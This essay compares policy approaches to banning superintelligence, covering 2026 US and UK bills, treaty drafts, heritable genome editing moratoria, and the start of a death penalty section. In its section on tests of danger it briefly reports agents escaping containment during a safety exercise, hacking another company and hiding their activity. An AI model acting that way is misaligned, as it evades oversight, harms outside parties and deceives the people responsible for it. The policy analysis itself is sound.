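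Still, the sponsors probably don't mean to outlaw every leading model of 2026. If the ban covered them all, the separate pause on advanced AI would have little left to cover. According to The Standard, the House bill also sets a higher threshold than the summary, because a system must surpass people and do so in most fields. Tom's Guide concludes that the law would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot.

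The tests of danger also differ between the wording of 3 September and the later summary. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they were doing. Escaping containment is not quite the same as subverting a shutdown command, but it is arguably a dangerous ability "like" it. If so, the wording of 3 September would have banned the agents permanently. The later summary drops the ability to subvert shutdown or conduct unauthorised cyberattacks from the definition. The department would instead supervise companies in removing such abilities, so they could repair a model that the earlier wording would have banned.

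The summary's test of danger is also vague because of the word "undermining". It lists "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as ways to disempower humanity, but undermining a government is much easier than overthrowing one. A system that could break into federal networks might meet the test, even if it could do nothing to the rest of humanity.

A low threshold for superintelligence makes a permanent ban harder for "not yet" advocates to accept. Someone may have signed the 2025 statement to stop companies from building a machine that outperforms everyone at nearly everything, but the American bill, if the summary is accurate, would also ban a controllable system that was only as good as a competent chemist, doctor or engineer. Dean Ball had predicted that a legal definition would cover systems that most people would welcome, and the bill's definition, as summarized, is a fair example.

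### What the British draft makes criminal

Sobel introduced his bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, had drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. An MP can introduce such a bill with little more than a title and publish the text later, so ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, is the best guide to its contents. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), written after the bill was introduced, quotes its definition of superintelligence, which matches the draft's except that "capabilities" has become "capability".

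The British bill's definition covers any system that can seriously damage the country's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It includes no test of intelligence, so a program that outperformed every living mathematician but could do nothing else would be legal.

This definition partly serves as an exit condition. If researchers built a machine that was cleverer than people in every peaceful field but unable to get round the authorities, the ban would not cover it. But the test is what the system *can* do, so a superintelligence that reliably obeyed the law would still be illegal if it could disable the police. A machine that outperformed people at almost everything would probably have that ability, so the definition would exempt few such machines.

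The main offences would be developing, deploying or operating such a system. Developing one would be a crime if done intentionally or recklessly. A developer couldn't defend deliberate work by saying it was meant to benefit people, followed a voluntary code of practice, or was a by-product of other research. The maximum sentence would be life imprisonment. Companies would face a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a court would normally have to order the model destroyed.

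ControlAI also tried to stop companies well before they reached superintelligence. Ministers would have to regulate four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Developers would have to take precautions against any material improvement in these skills, for example by filtering their training data. If a developer's work led to such an improvement anyway, courts would presume that the work had created a substantial risk of superintelligence.

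Using AI to automate AI research would be a crime in itself, with the same maximum sentence as building a superintelligence. The draft limits the offence to systems that act with "material autonomy", meaning that they choose or shape the aims and methods of the research without a person approving each stage in advance. Engineers could probably still have an AI system write code to their specifications, but they could not let it plan and run its own series of experiments.

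A court judging whether a developer was reckless has to consider any extra precautions the developer took, except those meant to manage the risks of a superintelligence rather than prevent one. This exception suits "never" advocates particularly well, because a laboratory that had spent ten years learning how to control superintelligence would get no credit for that work.

The draft also binds the Crown, so the government couldn't build a superintelligence either. ControlAI gives nobody permission to build and test one, which avoids the monopoly that Ball feared. If Ball is right that scientists can't show a superintelligence is safe without building it, they couldn't gather that evidence in Britain while this law was in force.

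### Bans with no written ending

Nothing in the British draft makes its ban on superintelligence expire, requires anyone to review it, or lets a minister lift it. Ministers can add to the list of precursor skills by regulation, but they would need a new Act of Parliament to make superintelligence legal. The draft's reviews and time limits apply only to particular measures. Ministers must review the register of regulated suppliers at least once a year and their assessment of the required precautions at least every six months. An emergency order to a company lasts six months at most, unless a minister renews it and gives Parliament the reasons.

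The American summary does not provide for the ban to end either. Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that reversing it would require Congress to act again, so the ban is "permanent" only in the sense that it would stay in force until repealed. Congress could repeal it with an ordinary law, signed by the president or passed over a veto, and Parliament could repeal the British ban with a majority in the Commons and the usual procedure in the Lords.

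A "not yet" advocate can support a ban with no exit clause and expect legislators to repeal it once the danger has passed. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, seems to have seen the American bill this way. He supported it in a personal capacity and called a ban "a positive change for the foreseeable future", according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Sobel similarly supported a bill with no expiry date by citing the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving's view that superintelligence should not be built "yet".

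If either bill became law, a "not yet" advocate who later wanted to repeal it would need a majority, while "never" advocates would only need to prevent one. Under the 2025 statement, she could at least argue that governments had met the two agreed conditions, but neither bill contains such conditions for her to cite.

Sanders had already used an exit clause in another bill. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building AI data centres until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. The text, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, provides that the moratorium "shall not be lifted until legislation is passed" that "expressly terminates" it. The clause adds little to the usual way of ending a law, since Congress could always have repealed the moratorium. But it prevents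 a later AI law from ending the moratorium by accident, and it makes clear that Sanders expected the moratorium to end. In September he included an ending for the pause on advanced AI but not for the ban on superintelligence, so it is reasonable to take "permanently" at face value.

Readers of the news could still miss the difference. Інше ТВ introduces the Atlantic essay by reporting that Sanders wants to pause the most powerful AI and ban superintelligence until a federal body guarantees that the technology is safe. In the bill, that condition applies only to the pause, not the ban. Reporters had made a similar change to the 2025 statement when they replaced "not lifted before" with "until", but the change to the bill makes a "never" text read as a "not yet" one.

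### How a treaty might end

A ban in one country does little if companies can move to another, and the British offences apply only if a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom. In *UK ASI Draft Bill*, ControlAI calls a domestic ban "a first step toward an international agreement". The bill would oblige the Home Secretary to "seek to secure" a worldwide prohibition, a duty the government could meet by trying and failing. The Home Secretary would also have to hold or co-host at least one ministerial meeting in each half of the year and report to Parliament annually. The draft lists what the agreement should contain, including inspections and measures to make other countries join, but doesn't say how long the agreement should last or how it should end. The American bill would also make an international ban US policy.

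The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows how the ending might work. They intend the halt to persist until AI development is "no longer catastrophically dangerous". They suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- Researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.
- There is an established consensus that methods for aligning a superintelligence work.
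- Governments have strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- A globally monitored project is ready to develop AI with due caution.

World leaders could add requirements about unemployment, concentration of power and other problems.

These conditions are more specific than those in the 2025 statement, and the second is close to the statement's scientific condition, but they don't include public buy-in. The monitored project would probably make it easier for scientists to predict that superintelligence *will* be safe, since they would know who was going to build it. Scher and colleagues hold the "not yet" position. They describe the halt as a postponement, potentially for decades, and hope that superintelligence will be beneficial "when eventually developed".

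However, they offer the conditions as suggestions and leave the details open to debate. The longer version by Scher and colleagues gives the treaty "unlimited duration", with a 12-month withdrawal process. The Executive Council, which the United States and China would lead, could also amend the treaty. So a "never" government could sign the articles and ignore the commentary. Ending the halt would depend on what the leading governments wanted at the time, much as repealing a national ban depends on what legislators want.

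The halt could also end because leaders fear that a secret project will build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders may one day have to weigh that risk against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Neither camp wants governments to lift a ban for that reason, but a list of exit conditions can't prevent them from doing so.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes the opposite default, an agreement that would end after five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. If governments still couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice.

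A reluctant government might accept a five-year term much more readily than an unlimited one. But any government that wanted to resume development would have a regular chance to do so by refusing to extend the term. "Never" advocates would have to persuade governments to renew the ban every few years, whereas under the treaty by Scher and colleagues they would mostly have to stop others from persuading governments to end it. A "not yet" advocate who thinks that alignment research will take twenty years should also prefer unlimited duration, even though it matches her position less closely.

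### Who backed the bills, and why

Some of the American bill's supporters work for the companies it would restrict. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported it because he thinks superintelligence might turn out either very well or very badly. "We shouldn't be playing such games," he said in a statement that Cappelletti quotes. He objects to the gamble, so better odds might change his mind. Scholz thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Neither argued that a safe superintelligence would be wrong.

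Sanders has given reasons for both a conditional and a permanent ban. In his office's announcement, he called for a ban on systems that "humanity cannot fully control", and Casar wanted to ban AI that was "too powerful to control". If control is the problem, a controllable superintelligence should be acceptable. But in his Atlantic essay, Sanders attacked technology leaders who regard humanity as a step towards something better, and he endorsed Pope Leo XIV's view that humanity must never be replaced or surpassed, according to Інше ТВ. A superintelligence surpasses people by definition, however well it behaves, so this view is a reason for a permanent ban.

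In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter on 11 September asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, lists signatories who rarely share a cause, including John McDonnell on the Labour left, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith, the Northern Irish unionist Arlene Foster and the former head of the civil service Robin Butler. The signatories also asked Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to build a "coalition of the willing" against what they called a national and international security threat.

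The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that this shift to national security matters more than whether Parliament passes the bill, because governments accept higher economic costs when they think it is at stake. The shift also suits a mixed coalition, since people who disagree about whether superintelligence would be good for humanity can agree that a private company shouldn't own something able to disable the army. They don't need to agree about a safe version, because the draft bill bans systems for what they could do to the state.

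It is not clear which of the prominent 2025 signatories backed, opposed or ignored either bill. A signatory's silence would be hard to interpret, since a person can want a ban and still dislike 20-year sentences or a new government department.

If shared texts split coalitions when they have to become law, as one theory holds, both bills should have caused trouble. The drafters replaced the open wording with bans that had no exit clause, and "not yet" advocates had the most to lose. Yet some people with "not yet" reasons supported the American bill, and there are few signs that the camps quarreled publicly over its permanence. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because hardly anyone expected either bill to pass. A "not yet" advocate can back a permanent ban as a protest when it is unlikely to become law, but would have more reason to ask for an exit clause if the vote were close.

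### Opposition and prospects

Cappelletti thought the American bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. President Trump resisted calls for more oversight, including from the heads of AI companies. According to The Standard, one of his executive orders ruled out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. The department that Sanders and Casar proposed would impose something close to such licensing.

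Some Republicans did support limited measures. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act with the Democrat Josh Gottheimer in September. Common Dreams reports that the bill would direct a federal agency to publish voluntary standards for the safe use of AI agents.

Populists agreed with Sanders more on data centres than on superintelligence. Axios describes opposition to the centres as a cause shared by Sanders and Steve Bannon. Landes reports that around 33 of roughly 45 local ballot measures restricting data centres passed in November 2026, but that voters were mainly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so their votes shouldn't be counted as support for a ban on superintelligence. The American bill's international section includes export controls as well as treaties. Bannon might like the export controls, since he wants to cut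 off China's access to American chips, but supporting them doesn't imply supporting the ban.

Landes reports that the Democrats won both chambers in the elections. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and an original sponsor of the House bill, then called on her party to put the pause and the ban at the top of its agenda "on day 1". Both bills were still in committee and would lapse if they did not pass before that Congress ended. Sanders said he would revive his when the new Congress met in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. A Democratic majority would probably still have to override a Trump veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber.

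The British government rejected Sobel's bill as the wrong approach. The bill was due for its second reading, the first debate on its general principles, on 13 November. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, and *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, written by lawyers for Mondaq before that date, called this one unlikely to get much further. It describes such bills as a way to raise awareness and put pressure on ministers. That may have made the bill worthwhile for ControlAI, which wants a treaty more than a British statute.

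### Banning or pacing

While the two bills were in the news, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for a milder approach, in which AI companies would deliberately pace the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. The Jakarta Post points out that this made it harder to dismiss calls for restraint as the worries of outsiders. It also gave "not yet" advocates possible new partners who shared their hope of eventually building superintelligence.

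Sanders answered when he presented his bill on 23 September. He compared the companies to a driver speeding towards a cliff, who needs to "hit the brakes" and not just ease off the accelerator, as Tom's Guide quotes him.

He also had reasons not to rely on the companies' word. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office had listed earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their systems became too dangerous, and claimed that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back them up. A law with prison sentences applies whether or not a company is willing to fall behind its rivals.

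In principle, pacing could be as strict as a pause. If safety research made no progress for five years, a company that let capabilities grow only as fast as safety could not advance them during that time. In practice, voluntary pacing lets each company keep building until it decides that it is going too fast, while Sanders and Casar's pause would stop everyone until the government has written its rules.

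The disagreement over the ban is deeper, because a slower pace still leads to superintelligence. TechRadar contrasts the permanent ban with OpenAI's idea of gradually raising the limits on AI's intelligence as safety techniques improve. A "never" advocate could not accept OpenAI's plan. A "not yet" advocate might, if independent scientists decided when to raise the limits and the public had a say. She would then agree more with Altman than with Sanders about how the ban should end, but more with Sanders about whether companies should be allowed to keep building now.

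## Heritable genome editing: safety and societal consensus as conditions

Ten years before the AI statement, scientists wrote two similar conditions, one about safety and one about society, into a text on heritable genome editing. Heritable editing makes changes to the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm cell that the resulting child can pass on. Doctors already use somatic editing, which changes other cells, such as blood cells, and affects only the patient. Almost everyone in this dispute supports somatic editing. They disagree about whether anyone should ever start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and whether the public has to agree first.

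### "Unless and until"

In December 2015 scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China held a summit on human gene editing in Washington. Its twelve organisers, led by the biologist David Baltimore, set out their conclusions in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015). They wrote that clinical editing of the germline, the cells that carry DNA from parents to children, would be irresponsible "unless and until" researchers had resolved the safety and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

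The AI statement's drafters don't seem to have said whether they had this text in mind, and the resemblance may be accidental. The two texts also differ in who has to agree. The AI statement requires consensus among scientists and "strong buy-in" from the public. The 2015 organisers asked for consensus from society, and didn't say how many scientists had to think the safety issues were resolved.

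They also tied the consensus to a "proposed application", so people could approve editing to prevent Tay-Sachs, an inherited disease that usually kills in early childhood, and still reject editing to make children taller. Superintelligence is harder to approve one use at a time, because a single system can do nearly everything.

Like "not lifted before", "unless" makes both conditions necessary but leaves open what happens once they are met. "Until" suggests that clinical use will then begin. The organisers strengthened that suggestion by calling for the question to be revisited "on a regular basis" as science and opinion changed. A "never" advocate could have agreed with the main sentence but might have questioned the need to keep revisiting the issue.

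The organisers supported laboratory research on embryos as long as nobody used the edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Researchers could therefore work on the safety condition without breaking the rule, whereas Dean Ball thought this would be impossible under a ban on superintelligence. But the National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) conceded that safety "could only be fully determined through human use". The Harvard geneticist George Church said in Scientific American's *Scientists Call for a Moratorium on Editing Inherited Genes* that proof would require waiting decades for edited children to grow up.

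### What happened to societal consensus

The American academies then appointed a committee to study the subject further. The National Academies' *Human Genome Editing* (2017) concluded that trials of heritable editing might go ahead after much more research, for compelling reasons and under strict oversight. It listed ten criteria. For example, doctors could edit embryos only to prevent a serious disease, and only if the parents had no reasonable alternative. The committee also asked for "broad ongoing participation and input by the public", a much weaker demand than the consensus the 2015 organisers had required, because the public can be consulted without agreeing.

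The committee openly expected people to support its criteria for different reasons, much like the judges in Cass Sunstein's incompletely theorised agreements. People who saw great benefits could treat the criteria as proper care, and people with doubts might find them strict enough to prevent the harms they feared. Opponents, the committee added, might even conclude that the criteria "would have the effect of preventing all clinical trials", so the "never" camp might in effect get a permanent ban from a conditional permission. The committee also admitted that terms such as "serious disease or condition" were "necessarily vague".

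The "never" camp was not persuaded. Marcy Darnovsky was then head of the Center for Genetics and Society, an American watchdog group that wants a permanent ban. In the group's *New Human Gene Editing Report is "Unsettling and Disappointing"*, she called the report "a green light". She pointed out that the 2015 organisers had required broad societal consensus, whereas the new committee would let the public comment on details but not decide "whether human germline modification is acceptable in the first place".

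She was right about the missing condition. Her group was less fair when it quoted the committee as concluding that trials "should be permitted", because the next words in the committee's summary are "only if". This mistake is easy to make with conditional wording, and here it made a permission with ten necessary conditions look unconditional.

According to *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a review of such statements, the German Ethics Council saw the same shift among experts. They had gone from calling heritable editing "impermissible as long as" its risks were undetermined to calling it "permissible if" the risks were accurately determined. Knowing the risks thus changed from a necessary condition to a sufficient one, which leaves neither "never" advocates nor the public any further say.

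#### He Jiankui and the second summit

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited human embryos with CRISPR-Cas9 to make the children resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. According to *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* (Cohen, 2019), at least half a dozen scientists had known of his plans or of the pregnancy and kept quiet at his request. A Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years.

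The news broke just before the second international summit, in Hong Kong, where He Jiankui presented his experiment. Baltimore again led the organisers. In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), they called the work irresponsible and objected to its weak medical rationale, poor design, failure to protect participants and secrecy. They also repeated that any clinical use "remains irresponsible at this time".

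The organisers of the 2018 summit did not make their conditions stricter after the scandal over gene-edited babies. Their summary of the 2015 statement omitted its requirement of societal consensus. Their own criteria included "attention to societal effects" instead, and they expected public acceptability to vary from country to country. They also thought it was time to define a "translational pathway", a route from laboratory research to trials in people. Anyone still unsure whether such trials should ever happen would have found this premature.

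#### The 2020 commission and the third summit

The American academies and Britain's Royal Society then set up an international commission, which worked out much of that pathway. In its first recommendation, the commission said nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could reliably make precise changes without causing unwanted ones. It used "unless and until" again, but only for this technical condition. In its second, it asked for "extensive societal dialogue" before any country decided whether to allow this use of editing. The Royal Society's *Heritable genome editing not yet ready to be tried safely and effectively* (2020), which announced the commission's report, also asked for dialogue.

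The commissioners wrote that there must first be "widespread societal engagement and approval", but they put this requirement in their explanatory text, not in the recommendation that people are most likely to quote. They considered the ethical questions outside their remit and gave no opinion on whether countries should permit a safe method. Scully (2020), in *Heritable human genome editing*, agreed with other commentators that this separation of science from ethics was artificial, but welcomed the commission's acknowledgement that the social questions existed.

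The commissioners were far more precise about the medical criteria. They would limit the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene. Parents would qualify only if they could not produce an unaffected embryo, or if they expected no more than a quarter of their embryos to be unaffected and had already tried embryo screening without success. Nobody has explained in similar detail how to recognise societal consensus.

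At the third summit, in London in 2023, the organisers used slightly stronger wording, writing that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time" (Royal Society, *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit*, 2023). They noted that public debate had not concluded, but didn't make its conclusion one of their minimum conditions.

| Text | Safety condition | What it requires of society |
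|---|---|---|
| National Academies, 2015 | Safety and efficacy issues resolved | Broad consensus that the proposed use is appropriate |
| National Academies, 2017 | Credible data on risks and benefits | Continuing public participation and input |
| National Academies, 2018 | Risks addressed | "Attention to societal effects" |
| National Academies, 2020 | Precise, reliable edits without unwanted changes | Extensive dialogue before a country decides |
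| Royal Society, 2023 | Reasonable standards of safety and efficacy | Legal permission and responsible governance |

A parliament could legalise heritable editing by a narrow majority against the wishes of most voters, and the 2023 condition of legal permission would still be met. Stop Designer Babies, a coalition that had gone to London to influence the outcome, complained of a "lack of concrete discussion of the values and social meaning" of the technology, according to Inf'OGM. The 2023 organisers did say that debate was needed to settle "whether this technology should be used". They also didn't repeat the call for a pathway to trials, so the "never" camp lost less in London than in Hong Kong.

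Different committees wrote these texts, with different tasks and only some members in common, and the first text did not bind the later ones, so they did not simply break a promise made in 2015. The later committees may also have had a good reason to avoid the word "consensus". Helen O'Neill, a geneticist at University College London, objected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a call for a moratorium on heritable genome editing* that there "has never been a broad societal consensus about anything in any country". If she is right, the 2015 condition amounted to a permanent ban, and "not yet" advocates had to loosen it for heritable editing ever to be allowed.

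The safety condition probably survived because there were always scientists whose job was to refine it. Nobody had the job of measuring societal consensus. The 2015 organisers asked the academies to create an international forum that would include religious leaders, patients and people with disabilities, but a discussion forum cannot declare a consensus. There is also no body that can declare public buy-in on AI.

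### The 2019 call for a moratorium

In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in Nature for a global moratorium. Eric Lander, who had helped organise the 2015 summit, led the group, which included two pioneers of CRISPR, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. Lander told Scientific American that two reasons for the call were He Jiankui's experiment and some scientists' focus on getting regulatory approval instead of societal consensus.

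As Cohen describes it, the plan had roughly these steps:

1. Governments pledge not to allow any clinical use for a fixed period, for which "five years might be appropriate".
2. After that, a country that wants to allow a particular use gives public notice.
3. It takes part in an open international assessment of whether the use is justified.
4. It makes sure that the use has broad support among its own people.

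The moratorium would expire on a set date, whether or not anyone had made editing safe. After that, a country could allow heritable editing only under certain conditions. Lander and his colleagues had restored societal consensus as one of them, but required it only within each country. They expected that nations "might well choose different paths", including a permanent ban. So a "never" advocate could hope to win in her own country, but public opposition there wouldn't stop a neighbouring country from going ahead. Edited people can move and have children anywhere, which is why the 2015 organisers had said that all nations share the human genome.

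The pledge would be voluntary. Lander said nobody could "drag a country to jail" and that enforcement would have to come from "international opprobrium". Francis Collins, who ran the US National Institutes of Health, endorsed the call. Victor Dzau, president of the US National Academy of Medicine, told Scientific American he fully supported the proposals. But Cohen noticed that the letter Dzau co-wrote for the same issue of Nature didn't mention a moratorium.

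### Why other scientists refused

The call split the twelve organisers of the 2015 summit. Lander, Paul Berg and Françoise Baylis signed it. Baltimore, Jennifer Doudna and George Daley did not, although all six had endorsed the "unless and until" wording less than four years earlier. None of the call's critics wanted to allow gene-edited babies in 2019.

Doudna, who had worked out with Charpentier how to use CRISPR-Cas9 for editing, had called for a moratorium in 2015. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Moratorium News Roundup*, the group asked her to sign and she declined. She told Scientific American that the time for a moratorium had passed and that the world now needed rules with consequences. Scientists who broke them, she said, should lose their funding, laboratories and the chance to publish.

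She was also worried about a moratorium "of indefinite length". Landon Getz and Graham Dellaire, in The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*, called this "somewhat of a straw man" because the proposal was temporary. But legislators can keep renewing a temporary ban. In December 2015 the US Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from spending money on reviewing research that involved heritable changes to embryos. The rule is part of a spending law, so it lapses unless Congress renews it. In theory this automatic expiry should suit the "not yet" camp, but the rule was still in force in 2026.

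Baltimore agreed that heritable editing was neither safe nor medically justified, but he hoped it would one day spare people from disease. He saw no need for a moratorium and accused the signatories of turning the issue into "one of semantics". Cohen reports that Jin-Soo Kim, who had helped organise the Hong Kong summit, thought a thorough investigation of He Jiankui and suitable punishments would do more good. Church thought existing laws in the United States, China and elsewhere were already stricter than a voluntary pledge.

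Baltimore, Daley and Church also asked how the moratorium would be enforced, how long it would last and who could end it, according to BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline*. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence have to answer the same questions. A fixed term settles the duration, but Robert Lechler, then president of Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences, complained that any such term would be "largely arbitrary". He had a point, since there was no particular reason to expect either safety or consensus by 2024.

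O'Neill argued that the word "moratorium" would deter research funders, many of which want projects to have a possible clinical use, and so would slow the work needed to make editing safe. The Hastings Center essay replied that the proposal would not restrict laboratory research. Both claims can be true, since funders can avoid a field that is still legal.

Lander found the argument over the word "moratorium" "boring" and thought everyone should "embrace the M-word", because a moratorium already existed in all but name. But the argument was also about substance. When a commenter on the Hastings Center essay asked what the call added to the conditions of 2017 and 2018, Getz answered that the earlier committees had set out *how* heritable editing might proceed, whereas the 2019 signatories had left open *whether* it should. A pause is a reasonable way to make time for that decision, but it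 offers much less to someone who has already decided in favour and is waiting only for the technique to improve.

That may explain why the quarrel broke out among people who all opposed clinical use for now. The "never" camp stayed on good terms with Lander's group, and the sharpest disagreement was between two versions of "not yet". The dispute also began before anyone could seriously claim that either condition had been met, which doesn't fit the idea that disputes over exit conditions start only when someone makes that claim. It fits better with the idea that coalitions come under strain when members try to turn a loose agreement into rules, since Lander's group had proposed a term, a procedure and a possible coordinating body.

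Some critics wanted no formal halt at all. Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, argued that neither a moratorium nor ordinary law was likely to work, and proposed an "informed adaptive consensus" among the researchers, clinicians and others directly involved in the field. Because this consensus is mainly among practitioners, a committee could satisfy it without showing that society approved.

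### A longer moratorium and the first companies

If governments had begun a five-year moratorium in March 2019, it would have ended in March 2024. In May 2025, three organisations that represent the cell and gene therapy field called for a ten-year moratorium. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) announced the call, which followed a conference in Washington that March. The International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, another of the three, justified the call in its own release (ISCT, 2025) by citing the lack of evidence that heritable editing is safe, the small number of cases in which families would need it, and "the absence of global ethical consensus".

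Consensus was again a requirement, this time a global one, but it was given as a reason for the moratorium and not clearly as a condition for ending it. Taken literally, a ten-year moratorium ends in 2035 even if people still disagree. The organisations' members mostly develop somatic treatments, so they had a commercial reason to keep the public from confusing these with edited babies. Executives in the same industry had published "Don't edit the human germline" in 2015.

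By late 2025 several companies were interested in heritable editing. In November the three organisations repeated their call in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). They cited commercial efforts to "normalize" heritable editing and rejected the argument that "the technology is ready". Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive as start-ups with ambitions in the area. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics.

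The science had also improved. CRISPR-Cas9 cuts both strands of DNA, and in embryos it can cause large unintended changes, even the loss of a whole chromosome. A newer technique, base editing, changes a single letter of DNA. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) describes two studies in which researchers used it to edit human embryos much more precisely. Amander Clark, a reproductive scientist who wasn't involved, had thought six years earlier that editing embryos was "a non-starter", but now thought therapeutic use might be possible one day. Serious obstacles remained, and according to Hunt the practice was illegal in 70 countries.

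Tie hopes that Origin's data will persuade Congress to end the ban on FDA reviews. "Safety must come first," she told NPR (*This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, 2026). She also said that if people can prove the technology safe, and it can help hundreds of millions of patients, it is "unethical to not pursue this research". She wants regulators, ethicists and patient advocates to help decide how people use it, but she does not list public agreement among the conditions for going ahead. She also does not address the objections of people who would oppose editing even if it were safe.

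She faces opposition from both camps. Robin Lovell-Badge, the biologist who chaired the 2023 summit's organisers, fears that a company in a hurry will make a mistake and "set back the field", which would hurt the families who might benefit later. Katie Hasson, who now runs the Center for Genetics and Society, does not want the field to succeed and fears "mass-produced, genetically engineered humans". Despite this difference, for now they want governments to do much the same thing about Origin.

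### Did the moratorium calls help the "never" camp?

The strongest "never" text is the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty that predates CRISPR. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if they do not aim to change the genome of any descendants. It makes no exception for methods that are safe or have public support. The treaty binds only the states that have ratified it, and Britain, for instance, has not. Its parties must also review it periodically in light of scientific developments, so the ban is not necessarily permanent.

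UNESCO's Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights, from the same year, is weaker than campaigners sometimes suggest. It calls the genome the heritage of humanity "in a symbolic sense". It rules out reproductive cloning as contrary to human dignity, but mentions germline interventions only as a practice that "could be". In 2015 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium on germline editing, according to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*. The recommendation sounds temporary, although no laboratory result could settle the concern about dignity that led to it.

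The Geneva Statement of 2020, written by a group of scholars and campaigners including Darnovsky and Baylis, called for a "course correction" in the public debate. It argued that people had wrongly presented heritable editing as a treatment, when it would create a new person rather than heal an existing patient. The group wanted the public to consider the social consequences before experts worked out the details. It did not demand a permanent ban, which made it easier for undecided people to join those who had already decided.

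Darnovsky's own group, the Center for Genetics and Society, wanted a permanent ban but still supported the 2019 moratorium. In *Proposed Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing is a Welcome First Step*, it called the proposal a "first step". In *Moratorium on Germline Gains Momentum*, it said that it had "always advocated for a permanent ban" and believed that careful public deliberation would lead to one. This is an honest way for a "never" advocate to sign a "not yet" text, because she says openly what she wants and bets that others will agree once they have had time to think.

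In 2019, sixty-two scientists, ethicists and executives wrote to the US health secretary in support of a moratorium on heritable genome editing. Some came from companies that develop gene-editing treatments, and few of them would have signed a declaration that altering human inheritance is wrong in itself.

Calling for a moratorium also had drawbacks for campaigners who objected to heritable genome editing in principle. Barbara Prainsack, a political scientist at the University of Vienna, told the Science Media Centre that governments tend to use moratoriums "when there are no objections to a technology in principle". Campaigners who have such objections but ask for a moratorium may lead the public to see the issue as a matter of timing. In countries that already had a ban, they were also asking for less than the law already provided. James Lawford Davies, a British lawyer, warned that a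 moratorium could cause confusion in the United Kingdom, where the law already clearly prohibited clinical use.

On balance, the calls probably helped the "never" camp. They didn't repeal any existing prohibition, and Lander's group reopened the question of whether to allow heritable editing after two committees had moved on to how to do it. The camp's bigger losses came from the reports of 2017 and 2018, which "never" campaigners hadn't endorsed. But the alliance depends on editing remaining unsafe. If base editing or a later technique met the 2020 commission's standards, scientists like Lovell-Badge would have little reason to keep opposing its use for the worst diseases, and the gene therapy companies might want to sell it. Darnovsky and Hasson would then have to win the argument about designer babies largely without the support of those scientists and companies.

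## The American death penalty: Furman, Gregg and the moratorium campaigns

Opponents of the American death penalty have lost allies because reformers met those allies' conditions. In 1972 five Supreme Court justices voted for a decision that in effect voided nearly every death penalty law in the country. Two of them thought the penalty was unconstitutional in all cases, while the other three objected to how the states were using it. Legislators rewrote their laws, the new laws satisfied two of those three justices, and executions resumed. Lawyers asked for another conditional halt in 1997, and a conditional halt in Illinois led to abolition there.

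### Five justices with five reasons

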